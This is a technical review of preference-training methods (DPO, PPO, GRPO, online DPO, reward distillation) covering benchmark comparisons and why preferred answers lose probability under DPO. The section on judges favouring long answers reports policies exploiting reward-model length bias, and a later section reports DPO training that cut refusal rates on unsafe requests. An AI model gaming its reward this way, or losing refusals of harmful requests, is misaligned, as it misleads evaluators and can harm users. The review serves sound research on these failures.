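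Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods on Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. One variant of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but DPO was slightly ahead at 0.5 billion. Two other GRPO variants did much worse than DPO at 1.5 billion, and one solved only about 5 per cent of the problems. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the gap at 1.5 billion parameters disappeared, and the five methods tested there finished within 0.54 points of one another. Li suggests that the choice of algorithm mainly affects how reliably a model puts its answer in the required format. Li did not run GRPO on the two larger models, so the study doesn't establish whether its advantage holds at larger sizes.

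In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), DPO and GRPO tied on GSM8K, but the model already solved 94 per cent of the problems before training. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest, GRPO solved six of 30 problems and DPO solved four. These counts are too small to rank the two methods.

The clearest recent win for DPO comes from *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), which compares DPO with training directly on a reward, using Anthropic's dialogue data. DPO did better with a Qwen model and much worse with a Gemma model. The table puts these results beside the others, with each model's score before either method was applied:

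| Experiment | Before | DPO | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues, Math500 problems | 47.4% | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3% | 53.2% | 75.2% |
| Li, GSM8K, 0.5 billion parameters | 19.6% | 34.0% | 32.5% |
| Li, GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | 31.2% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, GSM8K | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
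| *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Qwen | 79.0% | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Gemma | 50.1% | 54.2% | 75.9% |

The last two rows give win rates against the original chat model, excluding ties, for models that were first fine-tuned on example answers. Fine-tuning alone brought Qwen to 79 per cent. DPO then raised this by 3 points, while training on the reward lowered it by 5. Fine-tuning barely improved Gemma, but training on the reward then added 26 points. Without fine-tuning, DPO left both models slightly worse than the original, at about 47 per cent, while training on the reward brought them to 72 and 68 per cent. Xu and colleagues also found that DPO did much better after fine-tuning on answers from the preference dataset.

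The 2024 ranking therefore holds only in a weaker form. Training on an explicit reward still usually beats DPO on fixed data, sometimes by a wide margin. DPO can tie or win when the starting model is already close to the behaviour preferred in the data, or when there is little left to gain. PPO no longer looks like the best way to use an explicit reward, at least on small models with modest tuning.

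### Judges that favour long answers

Many of these scores come from a language model acting as judge, and the wording of its prompt can change which method wins. In the 2023 summarisation experiment, Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare the same DPO and PPO summaries with two different prompts. When the prompt asked only which summary covered the important information better, DPO won 47 per cent of the time. When it also asked which was more concise, DPO won 54 per cent of the time, closer to its 58 per cent win rate with human judges. They observed that GPT-4 with the simpler prompt preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

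Reward models can prefer longer answers too, and a policy trained on their scores learns to exploit this. Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers to general requests grow longer during training on freshly sampled answers, because their reward model favoured length. They adjusted the reward for length when choosing which saved version of each policy to test. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects its win rates for length, but the correction may not be enough. Lambert describes the Tulu 2.5 PPO models as "extremely yappy" despite their high length-corrected scores, and warns against trusting the benchmark blindly. DPO can lengthen answers too, so this bias doesn't always favour PPO, but it makes small differences in win rate hard to interpret.

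Programming and mathematics benchmarks mostly avoid the problem because a program can check the answers. But Xu and colleagues also used a program to supply the reward during programming training, so their large gains there show what PPO can do with a nearly perfect reward. PPO's 2.9-point coding lead in the Tulu 2.5 experiments is more relevant to ordinary preference training, because there PPO learned from a reward model fitted to comparisons.

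## Experiments that separate the reward model from fresh sampling

Several studies have investigated why PPO often does better than DPO by changing either the reward model or the source of the answers while holding the other fixed. Most use online DPO instead of PPO, so that every run has the same loss and a different optimiser can't explain the results.

Since online DPO often gets its labels from a reward model, it is more useful here to sort methods by what judges the answers:

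| What judges the answers | Fixed answers | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit reward model | Reward distillation, which trains the policy to match a reward model's judgements of stored answers | PPO, GRPO, and online DPO with a reward model as labeller |
| No separate reward model | Ordinary DPO on stored comparisons | Online DPO that labels new answers with its own implicit reward |

### How online DPO works

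Online DPO creates its training pairs as it goes along:

1. The current policy generates two or more answers to a prompt.
2. A labeller chooses a preferred answer and a rejected one.
3. The DPO loss raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.
4. The updated policy generates answers to the next prompts.

Suppose the policy generates four answers and a reward model scores them 0.2, 1.1, 0.7 and −0.3. Training uses the second answer as the preferred one and the fourth as the rejected one, and discards the other two. The loss uses only the order of the pair, not the size of the gap between their scores.

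New answers are useful because the DPO loss has no direct effect on answers that never appear in a pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a DPO update makes an answer more probable if it wins more of its comparisons than the implicit reward predicts, and less probable if it wins fewer. The probability of an answer without comparisons changes only through its similarity to other answers.

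Every new pair needs a label, and people are usually too slow to provide them all. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained for 4,000 steps with 32 pairs per step, so a single run needed 128,000 labels. Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced online AI feedback, in which a language model labels the pairs. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, the policy writes two answers, the judge picks one, and training applies the loss from DPO or a similar method. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges agreed with people more often when they scored answers than when they chose between two.

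To test whether a reward model is useful in itself, researchers have to train it on the same comparisons that DPO uses, because an outside judge would add information from other sources.

### Early evidence for fresh answers

Tang and colleagues compared training on stored and fresh pairs on four public datasets, using IPO's loss for both. In place of human raters, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel the datasets and evaluate the finished policies. They trained a 770-million-parameter preference model, the same size as the policy, on the relabelled data and used it to label the fresh pairs. Policies trained on fresh pairs were generally better at a given KL divergence, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers tried more settings for the runs on stored pairs.

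They then saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and trained a new policy on the pairs in shuffled order. On three of the four datasets, it did little better than a policy trained on the original stored pairs. The preference model's labels and the wider range of answers were not enough on their own, so the timing of the pairs must have mattered. A pair seems most useful when it contains answers the policy is currently likely to give.

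Training on better answers did not solve the problem either. The finished online policy generated both answers in each stored pair, and the 11-billion-parameter model labelled them, but a new policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point.

Tang and colleagues also found that a policy's ranking accuracy poorly predicted the quality of its answers. Policies trained on stored pairs ranked 60 to 70 per cent of those pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better answers.

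The benefit of fresh answers depends on how far the policy has to move. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained policies with PPO and varied how many answers each policy generated at a time, so that some updates used older answers than others. Fresher answers made training faster and more effective when the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model rarely gave, but made little difference when it favoured answers of about average length.

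### How often the answers need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues tested several refresh rates in 2025. In their semi-online DPO, a copy of the policy writes the answers, and a new copy replaces it after a set number of training updates. As in their comparison with GRPO, a checking program labelled the mathematics answers and a reward model labelled the rest. The starting model scored 47.4 per cent on Math500 and 27.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.

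| How often the answer-writing copy changed | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 updates | Not tested | 78.7% |
| Every update (online DPO) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain in mathematics and a little under half on general requests. Fresh answers provided the rest, though on general requests some of that remaining gain may reflect the reward model's bias towards length. In some runs the researchers also updated the reference model with the policy, so fresh sampling may not have been the only difference.

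The answers didn't have to be completely fresh. In mathematics, a refresh every 100 updates worked as well as one every update. Tang and colleagues had similarly found that shuffling their online pairs did no harm until the amount of shuffling became large. Developers can therefore generate many answers in parallel while training continues.

### Old and new pairs with the same optimiser

Swamy and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to explain the gap. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. Their explicit reward model learned from the same human comparisons as the DPO policy and started from the same fine-tuned model.

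The fine-tuned model generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them. The top and bottom summaries became the preferred and rejected answers in a new pair. Another copy of the fine-tuned model was then trained on these pairs with DPO, using the same settings and number of updates as ordinary DPO on the human comparisons.

The new pairs produced clearly better policies. When Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller and smaller shares of the human data, the win rate with new pairs stayed about 10 to 12 points higher.

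They also started from a policy already trained with DPO. The policy generated new summaries, the reward model ranked them, and another round of training on those rankings improved the policy further. A second pass through the human comparisons, with the same total number of updates, did not work as well. The round with new summaries also improved the policy's score on the training objective, so GPT-4o's preferences as the judge don't fully explain the gain.

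These experiments rule out the optimiser as the cause, but the 10 to 12 points measure the effect of the whole procedure, not just the source of the pairs. The best and worst of 25 summaries probably differ more in quality than a typical human-labelled pair. Each round also used answers from a fixed copy of the policy, so the answers were less fresh than in fully online training.

### Explanations that fell short

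One possible cause is that DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues think this contributes but isn't the full explanation, because their runs with old and new pairs used the same form of regularisation. Methods with no reference model, such as SimPO, can also do well.

Another possibility is that extra pairs make the problem easier to solve, as in the Sudoku comparison. To test this, the researchers generated and labelled summaries for additional posts, which nearly tripled the training data, but the win rate barely changed. The test is only partial because the extra pairs came from new posts, and more summaries of the original posts might have helped more.

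Reward models might also be better than policies at learning from varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote every summary and GPT-4o labelled the pairs. A further round of online DPO still improved the DPO policy, which counts against this explanation.

In the same experiment, when the fine-tuned model wrote the answers in both the stored and the new pairs, training on the reward model's labels did about as well as training on GPT-4o's. The paper treats this result as unsurprising. The reward model gave an advantage only after the policy had changed and was writing different summaries.

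Finally, explicit rewards might generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared an explicit reward, a DPO reward, and a reward based on log-probabilities without a reference model. The explicit reward was the most accurate on held-out human comparisons and the DPO reward the least. The order was the same when they used each reward to choose the best of several new summaries. But the explicit reward was already more accurate on familiar data, so better generalisation can't be the original cause.

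### A simple reward and a complicated policy

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In their example of a maze, a reward model has to learn only that a route should reach the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. A maze with 100 junctions and two choices at each has about 10³⁰ possible policies, and a few example routes leave most of the turns undetermined.

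In their account, the two-stage method first learns a simple reward, or verifier, from the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to search for a policy that does well on it. The search therefore covers only policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO's covers every policy that fits the comparisons, including many that fit by accident. They prove that if the reinforcement learning stage works perfectly, the result is the same as fitting the policy directly within the smaller set of policies.

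To explain why a reward model as large as the policy would learn something simpler, Swamy and colleagues point to evidence that large networks tend to find simple functions when simple functions fit the data. In their tests, reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as ones of the same size, and larger reward models were no better. This suggests that judging these summaries is fairly simple.

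If this account is correct, the advantage should disappear on tasks where writing is no harder than judging. The researchers tested two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and a round of online DPO improved the DPO policy by at most about 1 percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A model could judge summaries exactly by this measure only if it knew the human-written summary, which it could then copy. Online DPO brought no improvement on this task, although a second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

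Both results match the prediction, but other explanations are possible. Stored pairs may already cover most of the two-word summaries that a policy is likely to generate, so fresh sampling would add little. On the ROUGE-L task, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help, because the content of the human summary is hard to infer from comparisons alone.

The tie on the narrower dataset is also hard to explain on this account. If a simple reward narrows the search, its labels should have helped even when the answers came from the same source. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others, which seems fair.

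### Whether recognition without writing contradicts it

Razin and colleagues found that a DPO-trained policy could recognise valid routes through a network almost perfectly without being able to write one. This conflicts with Swamy and colleagues' suggestion that implicit rewards are less accurate on held-out comparisons because DPO has to learn something as complex as the policy. The policy learned to judge routes without learning to write them, so an implicit reward doesn't always face that difficulty. The way implicit rewards depend on individual tokens may better explain their lower accuracy.

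The two findings are compatible on the quality of the finished policy. A policy that can check routes but not write them is a clear case where judging is easier than writing, and it shows that DPO can learn to judge routes without learning to write them. A second stage could in principle use that ability to produce better answers.

However, fresh sampling would not have been enough in that experiment, because the policy never wrote a valid route for a labeller to reward. The two-stage method needs either a policy that succeeds at least occasionally or a reward that increases with partial progress.

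### An explicit reward on fixed answers

Researchers can use reward distillation to test an explicit reward without fresh sampling. They fit a reward model to the comparisons, use it to score the same stored answers, and train the policy to match those scores. Distilled DPO, the version by Fisch and colleagues (2024), trains the policy so that the gap between two answers' implicit rewards matches the gap between their reward model scores. If the scores differ by 1, the target is an implicit gap of exactly 1, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap on a pair with a single label.

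In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) propose DP3O, a variant that uses probabilities instead of scores. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a 73 per cent chance of winning, DP3O mixes that figure with the original label, which counts as 100 per cent. With equal weights, the target is 86.5 per cent. The policy can then treat a close decision differently from an obvious one.

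They tested both forms of distillation on Anthropic's dialogue data with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A larger reward model supplied the true preferences and judged the results. The explicit reward model used for distillation started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and learned from the same pairs. Iterative DPO used this reward model too, to label new answers in three rounds. The win rates below average two comparisons, one with the starting model's answers and one with the preferred answers in the dataset:

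| Method | Answers | Average win rate | Gain in true reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 hours |
| Distilled DPO | Fixed | 64.6% | 1.33 | 1.54 hours |
| DP3O | Fixed | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | Refreshed each round | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 hours |

DP3O was nearly 5 points behind iterative DPO in this experiment, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable. It took 42 per cent less training time. DP3O's gain over DPO was smaller on larger models. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1 to 17.6 per cent with Mistral-7B and from 18.2 to 19.3 per cent with Llama-3-8B.

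They also replaced the explicit reward model with a DPO-trained model, whose implicit reward supplied the probabilities for the same stored answers. The resulting policy had a lower win rate and true reward. This is good evidence that the kind of reward matters in itself, since neither the answers nor the distillation method changed.

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues flipped training labels at random. The implicit reward could memorise them completely, while the explicit reward did no better than guessing. Because it can't fit arbitrary labels, the explicit reward may be less easily misled by errors in the data, which could explain the earlier result. The test also fits the idea that reward models learn simpler functions, though the simplicity here seems to come partly from the form of the output layer.

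Distillation also bears on the argument about narrowing the search, because it passes a simple reward model's scores to the policy, but only for stored answers. If those scores were all that mattered, DP3O should have come closer to iterative DPO. Training seems to need fresh answers so that the reward model can score what the policy has begun to write.

### Fresh answers without a reward model

In the remaining cell of the grid, the policy judges its own new answers. Chen and colleagues (2024) added a stage after ordinary DPO training in which the policy generates several answers to a prompt, calculates the implicit reward of each, and trains on the answers with the highest and lowest rewards as a pair. Swamy and colleagues found that using a DPO reward to choose among a DPO policy's summaries could improve its output, although an explicit reward model chose significantly better. In the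 Gemma-2B experiment by Lin and colleagues, online DPO also gained much less from labels based on the implicit reward than from labels based on an explicit reward model.

The strongest results for self-labelling come from *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Each update has two parts. The first is ordinary DPO on a human-labelled pair. In the second, the policy generates several new answers and scores them with its implicit reward. The update then makes answers that score above the group's average more probable, subject to a separate KL penalty.

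Suppose β is 0.05 and the policy writes two answers, one four times as probable as under the reference model and the other equally probable under both. Their implicit rewards are 0.069 and 0, so training raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. In effect, the policy applies changes it already learned from the human pairs to its current answers and strengthens them, which can include strengthening mistakes. When the researchers reduced the penalty almost to zero in the second part, the policy moved rapidly away from the reference model and its win rate fell.

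They trained Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. All the win rates are against the fine-tuned starting model:

| Method | Judge of fresh answers | Anthropic dialogue | UltraFeedback (AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 84.3% | 68.7% |
| Online DPO | Explicit reward model | 81.7% | 69.3% |
| PPO | Explicit reward model | 80.9% | 72.8% |
| GRPO | Explicit reward model | 81.6% | 73.3% |
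| Ultra-DPO | Implicit reward | 87.8% | 77.9% |

Online DPO had no consistent advantage over ordinary DPO here, contrary to most of the earlier results. On the dialogue data, the starting model had been fine-tuned on the preferred answers, so the stored pairs may have been close to its own outputs. Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh sampling matters least in that situation. This explanation is weaker for UltraFeedback, where the starting model had been trained on a different dataset.

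Ultra-DPO had no explicit reward model or extra human labels but still did better than DPO, so fresh answers can help even when the policy judges them itself. When He, Guo and colleagues varied the regularisation of each method, Ultra-DPO's win rate kept improving at KL divergences where DPO's had started to fall, so a weaker penalty alone would not have given DPO the same result.

Ultra-DPO's lead over PPO and GRPO is harder to interpret because it continued to train on human-labelled pairs alongside the fresh answers, and those methods did not. To test whether the implicit reward helped, the researchers would have had to keep the human pairs and score the fresh answers with an explicit reward model. Given the results from Lin and colleagues, that combination might do even better.

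### How much each factor explains

Some of these experiments allow a rough division of the gain:

| Experiment | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, dialogue | Add explicit judgements of fixed answers | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, dialogue | Replace fixed answers with fresh ones | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| Lin and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Add fresh answers with implicit labels | 10.1% | 11.1% |
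| Lin and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Replace implicit labels with explicit ones | 11.1% | 13.9% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, Math500 | Add fresh answers, with the same checking program | 53.7% | 58.7% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Add fresh answers, with the same reward model | 53.2% | 83.1% |

In the first pair of rows, an explicit reward on fixed answers accounts for half of the 9.4-point gap between DPO and iterative DPO. With distilled DPO in place of DP3O, the share falls to about a seventh. Measured by true reward, the shares are about a third and a fifth. In the experiments with Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs and Swamy and colleagues' single-source pairs, a reward model's labels alone contributed close to nothing. An explicit reward without fresh sampling therefore seems to explain between almost none and about half of the gain.

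In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, fresh answers without an explicit reward accounted for about a quarter of the gain. Switching to explicit labels, still on fresh answers, added the other three quarters. Neither factor has a fixed share, because a reward model contributes more when the policy writes answers that the dataset lacks, and those answers are more useful when something can rank them accurately.

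Fresh sampling can do harm when the reward model ranks responses poorly. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with some of the labels in the human data flipped. With 30 per cent flipped, iterative DPO had an average win rate of 54.4 per cent, compared with 49.1 for DPO and 59.6 for DP3O. With 45 per cent flipped, DPO scored 37.6 and DP3O 39.9, but iterative DPO fell to 11.3. It fell so far because it trained repeatedly on rankings from a reward model that had learned very little.

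None of these studies tested all four cells of the grid with the same model, comparisons and computing budget. An experiment that did could measure how much of the gain depends on combining an explicit reward with fresh answers.

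## Why preferred answers can lose probability under DPO

During DPO training, the preferred answers in the dataset often become less probable, even while the loss falls. This is likelihood displacement. It is possible because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, measured from the reference model. Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −10, and β is 0.1:

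| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both answers fall | −12 | −20 | 8 | 0.371 |
| Preferred answer rises | −2 | −10 | 8 | 0.371 |

In the middle row, the preferred answer has become about seven times less likely and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely. A developer presumably wants the result in the last row, but the loss is the same in the middle and last rows.

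The two answers in the middle row have together lost less than 0.01 per cent of the policy's total probability, because neither was likely to begin with. The loss becomes serious when many similar answers also lose probability, or when answers are so short that each has a large share of the total.

Preferred answers often lose probability under DPO. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that their average log-probability falls on both training and test data, and *ACPO* (2026) describes the same decline in models that answer questions about images. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes through a summarisation dataset. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63 per cent lost more in every later pass.

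### Why similar answers fall together

Each answer has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how strongly each of the model's parameters affects its log-probability. A DPO update moves the parameters in the direction of the preferred answer's gradient minus the rejected answer's. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out the effect of one small update:

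change for preferred answer ∝ |g₊|² − g₊ · g₋

change for rejected answer ∝ g₊ · g₋ − |g₋|²

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients of the log-probabilities are g₊ = (1, 1) for the preferred answer and g₋ = (2, 1) for the rejected one. DPO updates the parameters in the direction g₊ − g₋ = (−1, 0), which lowers the first parameter and leaves the second unchanged. In units of the step size, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 2. The gap between them widens even though both answers become less likely, because lowering the first parameter reduces the rejected answer's log-probability more.

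According to the formula, the preferred answer can lose probability only if the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the preferred answer's, however similar the two gradients are. The rejected answer's gradient can be longer when that answer contains more tokens, or when earlier fine-tuning has already made the preferred answer likely.

Jian and colleagues tracked these quantities in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The probability of the preferred answers rose slowly at first and then declined, and the expression for its change switched from positive to negative, as the formula predicts.

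Training on one pair also affects the probabilities of answers in other pairs. Kim and colleagues found that after one training step on a single pair, the probability of the preferred answer rose and that of the rejected answer fell. When they took one step on a whole dataset, the probabilities of many preferred answers fell. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between answers in different pairs.

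### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that the probability lost by preferred answers can go to answers with the opposite meaning. They explain this using the table, with one row per token, that a language model uses to predict the next token. Training on a pair of one-token answers moves the model's hidden representation in the direction of the preferred token's row minus the rejected token's row, and any other token whose row points in that direction gains probability.

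For example, suppose each row holds a single number for agreement, which is 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the representation by −1 − (−2) = 1, towards agreement. If only the representation changes, each unit of movement changes the scores of the three tokens by 1, −1 and −2:

| Movement of the representation | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes (not compared) |
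|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.86 |

"No" gains on "Never" at every step, as the label requires, but "Yes" ends up as the most likely answer.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs:

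| Model | Preference | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", and "Yes" with a leading space |

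The largest fall, in the last row, was harmless because the probability went to other ways of writing the same word. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Each run used one prompt and one-token answers, so the falls can't be caused by conflicts between prompts or the complexity of long answers.

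Jian and colleagues argue instead that the lost probability mostly goes to whichever answer was already the most likely. To test this, they asked a small Qwen model to compute 11 × 12, then trained it with DPO on five correct and five incorrect responses, leaving out its most likely response. The correct responses gained probability, but so did the omitted one.

If a model lowers one answer's score and changes nothing else, the other answers gain probability in proportion to what they already have, so the most likely of them gains most. But this can't explain the results for "No" and "Never", where the preferred token was the most likely answer before DPO.

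### Refusals that turned into compliance

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could make a model less safe. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and had each model write two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled refusals as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. DPO training on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse more often, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates fell similarly on the test prompts.

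Both models already refused most of the requests, so over 70 per cent of the pairs consisted of two refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another resembles training it to prefer "No" to "Never". The refusal rate dropped whether the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant answers.

To find the harmful pairs before training, they developed a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

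CHES = H₊ · H₋ − |H₊|²

H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the model's hidden representations over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers, respectively. The score has the same form as the condition under which one gradient step lowers the preferred answer's probability, but with hidden representations in place of gradients.

The researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by score. Preferred answers lost more probability in higher-scoring sets and gained probability in the lowest-scoring set. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict whether preferred answers would lose probability. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, so they corrected the score for length before using it to filter data.

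Keeping only the 5 per cent of refusal pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Filtering may therefore require discarding most of a dataset, at least when the answers come from a model that already behaves well. DPO caused no displacement on a separate dataset with more varied answers and human labels.

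### Tests with a toy model and with Baichuan2

In *3D-Properties* (ICLR 2025), Yan, Miao and colleagues attribute displacement to an imbalance in DPO's gradients. If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.01, the loss is 40 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected answer's probability as to the same change in the preferred answer's. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the loss becomes ever more sensitive to it, without limit, and less sensitive to the preferred answer's probability. The researchers conclude that DPO turns into a method for suppressing rejected answers.

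They find no such imbalance in reward models, but they compare DPO's sensitivity to probabilities with the reward model's sensitivity to scores. A DPO policy's equivalent of a score is a log-probability, and the DPO loss is equally sensitive to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. They also report in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size. Shared tokens and parameters seem to better explain why the preferred answer also loses probability.

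Yan and colleagues trained a small network on a toy problem with four prompts and ten answers, two of which appeared in no comparison. The preferred answers gained probability at first, but with longer training they lost it along with the rejected answers, while the two unseen answers gained. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this setup exaggerates the effect because it reuses the same data far more often than ordinary DPO does.

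They also trained two Baichuan2 language models on mathematics problems, changing who wrote the answers. The scores are the share of solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets:

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | No DPO training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1% | 47.5% |
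| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B | A Qwen model | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset solutions | A Qwen model | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Both models did best when trained on Baichuan2's own answers, and the rejected answers' probability fell most slowly in those runs. Yan and colleagues take this as support for their explanation. But the larger model's second-best result came from pairs in which it had written neither answer, which their explanation doesn't predict. Also, the smaller model was trained on the larger one's answers instead of its own.

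The refusal experiment also used answers from the model the policy started from, but DPO did serious harm there. The contents of the pairs probably explain the difference. For mathematics, GPT-4 chose the best and worst of eight attempts at each problem, and the researchers dropped problems where all the attempts were equally good or bad. Most of the refusal pairs contained two answers of the same kind. A model's own answers seem to help only if the two in each pair differ in a way that matters.

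### Labels that call for an infinite reward

DPO has another weakness that is easy to confuse with displacement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two answers is the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. The gap is 4.6 if 99 per cent of people choose the same answer, 6.9 if 99.9 per cent do, and infinite if everyone does.

Most datasets have one label per pair, so the observed share of labels favouring the preferred answer is always 100 per cent. The loss is then lowest when the rejected answer has zero probability, however little the preferred answer has. Changing β doesn't help, because at any β the loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities is infinite. The penalty for leaving the reference model therefore has no effect on such a pair at the optimum.

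Explicit reward models have the same problem, but *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch et al., 2024) argues that they are a good way to add regularisation, and that distilling their scores into the policy avoids DPO's degenerate solutions.

Azar and colleagues responded to the problem with IPO. As Yan and colleagues describe it, IPO replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself, which can't exceed 1. The IPO loss for a pair is:

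loss = (log(π(y₊)/ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/ref(y₋)) − 1/(2η))²

The number η sets the target gap. At η = 0.1, which Yan and colleagues used, the target is 5, and training pushes the gap back down if it exceeds that. The target shrinks when people disagree about a pair. If 73 per cent prefer one answer, it is (0.73 − 0.27) × 5, or 2.3. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) proves that minimising this loss gives the same policy as maximising the chance of being preferred, minus a KL penalty.

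IPO limits the gap between the answers but not how far both can fall. In the opening example, if the preferred answer fell from −10 to −12 and the rejected one from −10 to −17, the gap would be exactly 5 and the IPO loss would be zero. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO as well as DPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on Anthropic's dialogue data with either method lowered scores on mathematics and common-sense benchmarks unrelated to that data.

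### Repairs

The simplest fix is to add a likelihood term, which rewards the policy for giving the preferred answer more probability. In the two-parameter example, at the start of training and with β at 0.1, DPO pushes the preferred answer's probability down with a strength of 0.05. The likelihood term pushes it up with a strength of twice the term's weight, so any weight above 0.025 reverses the fall. In the refusal experiment, this fix prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

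DPO-Positive adds a penalty meant to stop the preferred answer from losing probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead weakens the gradient that lowers the rejected answer's probability, by an amount that depends on both answers' current probabilities. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that keeps the pair's total probability roughly constant, so any probability the rejected answer loses should go to the preferred one.

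Yan and colleagues weakened DPO's downward push on rejected answers by giving them a smaller β than preferred ones. On a poem-writing task, performance peaked when the β for rejected answers was about 0.08, against 0.1 for preferred answers, and fell when they lowered it further. Unequal β values also break the derivation of DPO, because the unknown constant log Z no longer cancels.

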